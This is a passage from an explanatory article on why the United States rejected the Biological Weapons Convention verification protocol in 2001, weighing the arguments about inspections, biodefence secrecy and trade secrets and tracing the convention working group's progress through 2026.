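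Biology offers no such advantage, because almost any sizeable laboratory or factory could make a weapon. Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands, if not tens of thousands, and said it changed often. The declared sites would be close to a random sample of these, and inspectors would visit only a random sample of the declared sites. Most visits would be in countries with large biotechnology industries, which he considered the least likely to cheat.

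More evidence for part of this argument soon appeared. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that a Pentagon agency had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from ordinary commercial equipment, to learn how easily an enemy could do the same. The factory made only harmless bacteria, but one making weapons could have been just as inconspicuous.

Random visits might have had little chance of finding a weapons programme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that inspectors visit one in ten declared sites each year and have a 20% chance of noticing a weapons programme at a site they visit. A programme at a declared site then has a 2% chance of being discovered each year, or about 10% over five years. Random visits to declared sites would not find a programme at an undeclared site.

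Investigations would have had a better chance, because inspectors could go where the evidence pointed. An outbreak like the one in Sverdlovsk is hard to hide, and Mahley himself said that the effects of a weapons programme were some of the less ambiguous evidence that one existed. He complained that other countries had tried to restrict investigations of outbreaks. That was a good reason to strengthen this part of the draft, but he said that no modification would allow it to achieve its objectives.

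He argued that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". He was probably right that the information would not be complete. The inspectors in Iraq never had complete information either, but what they had was useful enough to help force a confession. However, it took them four years, with powers that few countries would accept unless they had just lost a war.

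### Biodefence and company secrets

Researchers who develop vaccines and germ detectors have to study which attacks would succeed. An enemy could therefore use a full account of their work to find where a country is vulnerable. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant in the talks had described, so it risked revealing the most.

The United States also had projects that other governments might have questioned. The same *New York Times* report revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon planned to make a strain of anthrax that might resist vaccines. Officials said this work was defensive and legal. Foreign inspectors might have disagreed, which gave Washington a less respectable reason to dislike declarations and other countries a good reason to want them.

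Companies worried about their trade secrets. Mahley said that a plant's capacity could reveal the size of its market, and its layout could show a competitor how to produce more efficiently. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, reports that private industry groups were sceptical of the proposed system. The main association of American drug companies opposed routine visits and would accept only investigations of specific suspicions. Its members would have borne much of the cost of visits and gained little from them, but the risk to their secrets could still have been real.

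The prediction that inspectors would learn commercial secrets was easy to test, unlike most of the predictions in this dispute. Britain and several other countries held practice visits at vaccine plants and laboratories in the 1990s, and British officials concluded that inspectors could do useful work without learning such secrets. Managers could, for example, cover a piece of equipment or withhold part of a document. The visits are good evidence that a cooperative plant can protect its secrets, but much weaker evidence that inspectors would detect cheating, because these plants had no weapons to hide.

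Mahley's two objections, that visits would be too weak to reveal a weapon and that they could still reveal a company's secrets, can both be true. A plant that makes weapons can destroy its bacteria and clean its tanks before the inspectors arrive, while a legitimate plant cannot rearrange its whole production line to hide its secrets. Mahley added that a company that used every available protection might look as if it had something to hide.

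The protections also made cheating easier, and the United States had asked for some of them. Mahley acknowledged that the section on biodefence included "a number of elements the United States has demanded", but complained that gaps in the declarations would let a cheating country conceal significant work. He also thought closing them would expose too much. If so, no version of the protocol could have satisfied the United States, and six years of amendments had been largely pointless.

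### The other governments

Most of the other negotiators wanted to finish the protocol. The previous session had ended in May "with applause and some sense of accomplishment" (Rissanen, 2001, *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*). In the two days before Mahley spoke, speakers representing over 50 of the roughly 55 countries in the talks supported Tóth's text as the basis for an agreement (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*). On the day of the rejection, India's ambassador said he was confident of concluding a protocol (Sood, 2001, *Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*).

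Some Americans also supported the draft. James Leonard, a former disarmament ambassador, told Congress that month that it was clearly imperfect but that completing it would make the country safer. His testimony appears alongside Mahley's in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (Mahley, 2001). The full title of *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) calls the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments".

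*The BWC Protocol* (Ward 2004) argues that the talks would have failed anyway, because some countries had wanted all along to weaken the convention. Mahley gave a supporting example, in which one delegation demanded that members dissolve their separate export controls, which Western countries use to keep dangerous germs and equipment from suspected weapons makers. The broad support for Tóth's text is evidence against Ward, though countries could more easily accept the text as a basis for negotiation than sign it.

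The talks worked by consensus and could not continue without the United States, so nobody found out whether inspections worked. Several delegates had wanted to carry on, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). A protocol without the United States, which had the largest known biodefence programme, would have covered much less, but it would have tested inspections in practice.

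### What Washington offered instead

Mahley had said that the United States would explore alternatives over "the next several months", and President George W. Bush announced some on 1 November 2001. By then, letters containing anthrax had begun killing Americans. The FBI later concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them.

| American proposal | What became of it |
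|---|---|
| Make work on biological weapons a crime in every country | In 2004 the Security Council required all states to have such laws against terrorists and other private groups |
| A UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks and alleged attacks | The UN updated its existing procedure for alleged attacks, but has no permanent inspectors |
| A way to resolve doubts about whether a member is complying | Members agreed on no new procedure |
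| Better control of infectious disease | The World Health Organization adopted stronger reporting rules in 2005 |
| National oversight of dangerous germs and genetic engineering | Each country still makes its own rules |
| A code of conduct for scientists | Voluntary codes only |

The proposals on terrorism and disease made the most progress, far more than those on governments that cheat, even though Soviet and Iraqi cheating was a main reason for the talks. New criminal laws would not have stopped either country's weapons programme, because the government running the programme would also have been in charge of enforcing the laws.

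In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the members suspended their conference for a year. When they met again, they settled for annual meetings of experts. Mahley (2005) called these meetings "extremely constructive" in *Biological Weapons Convention Experts Meeting* and said they had renewed awareness of the importance of national measures. In 2006 the members set up a three-person support office for the convention.

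### The working group since 2022

In 2022 the members created a working group to strengthen the convention, and put verification back on the agenda. The Italian diplomat Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, said this had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock", according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

The group works by consensus, and progress has been slow: it missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025. CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 members were still divided over whether all verification measures must be legally binding. In August American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification. They also proposed deleting a reference to voluntary guidelines for scientists that China wanted to keep,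 although the United States had called for a code of conduct in 2001. But most countries broadly supported the draft, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two that had raised objections in recent sessions.

The old dispute over exports also continues. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes some countries demanding easier access to biological materials and technology while others defend their right to refuse a sale.

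By the end of August members had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least provisionally, and had five working days left. The last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, and that the convention still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

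The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), in its October 2025 version, recommends setting up another working group to develop verification measures. That group would report to a conference due in 2032, so even complete success for the current group would not produce inspectors. The draft also encourages governments to hold practice inspections with industry, as Britain and others did in the 1990s.

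Meanwhile, members exchange annual reports on their laboratories and other relevant activities, but nobody verifies these reports. Members had submitted 117 reports for 2025 by early December of that year, the sixth record in a row, according to CBW Events' *Slow reading* (2025). The convention has about 190 members, so more than a third had not submitted a report.

### Deterrence or false confidence

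A weak inspection system might have deterred some governments. In the invented example, a government cheating at a declared site had a 10% chance of being caught over five years. That risk could be enough to stop a government that feared sanctions or war, though probably not one that thought its survival depended on the weapon.

Mahley's side feared that weak inspections would reassure people too much. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a country has a weapons programme at one of its declared sites. If inspectors would have only a 10% chance of finding such a programme over five years, finding nothing in that time should lower the officials' estimate only to about 18%. Officials who understood this would stay on guard. Those who took five clean years as proof of innocence might cut spending on vaccines and intelligence, leaving their own country less safe than before, even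 though the inspections could also deter cheating.

The history since 2001 does not show which effect would have been larger. Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, but the American government believes that Russia and North Korea have programmes that violate the convention. A protocol might have exposed these programmes, but either country could have refused to join or hidden its work at undeclared sites.

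Inspectors might also have helped to clear countries that were falsely accused. Mahley feared that visits would encourage unfounded allegations, but governments have made such allegations without visits. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of supporting weapons work at laboratories in Ukraine, and the Security Council voted down its request for an investigation. A standing team of inspectors could have examined the laboratories and published its findings, although Russia might not have accepted them.

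Mahley had hoped for consensus on a new approach within months. On 21 August 2026, delegates in Geneva finally agreed on a few paragraphs about what a future verification group should discuss.
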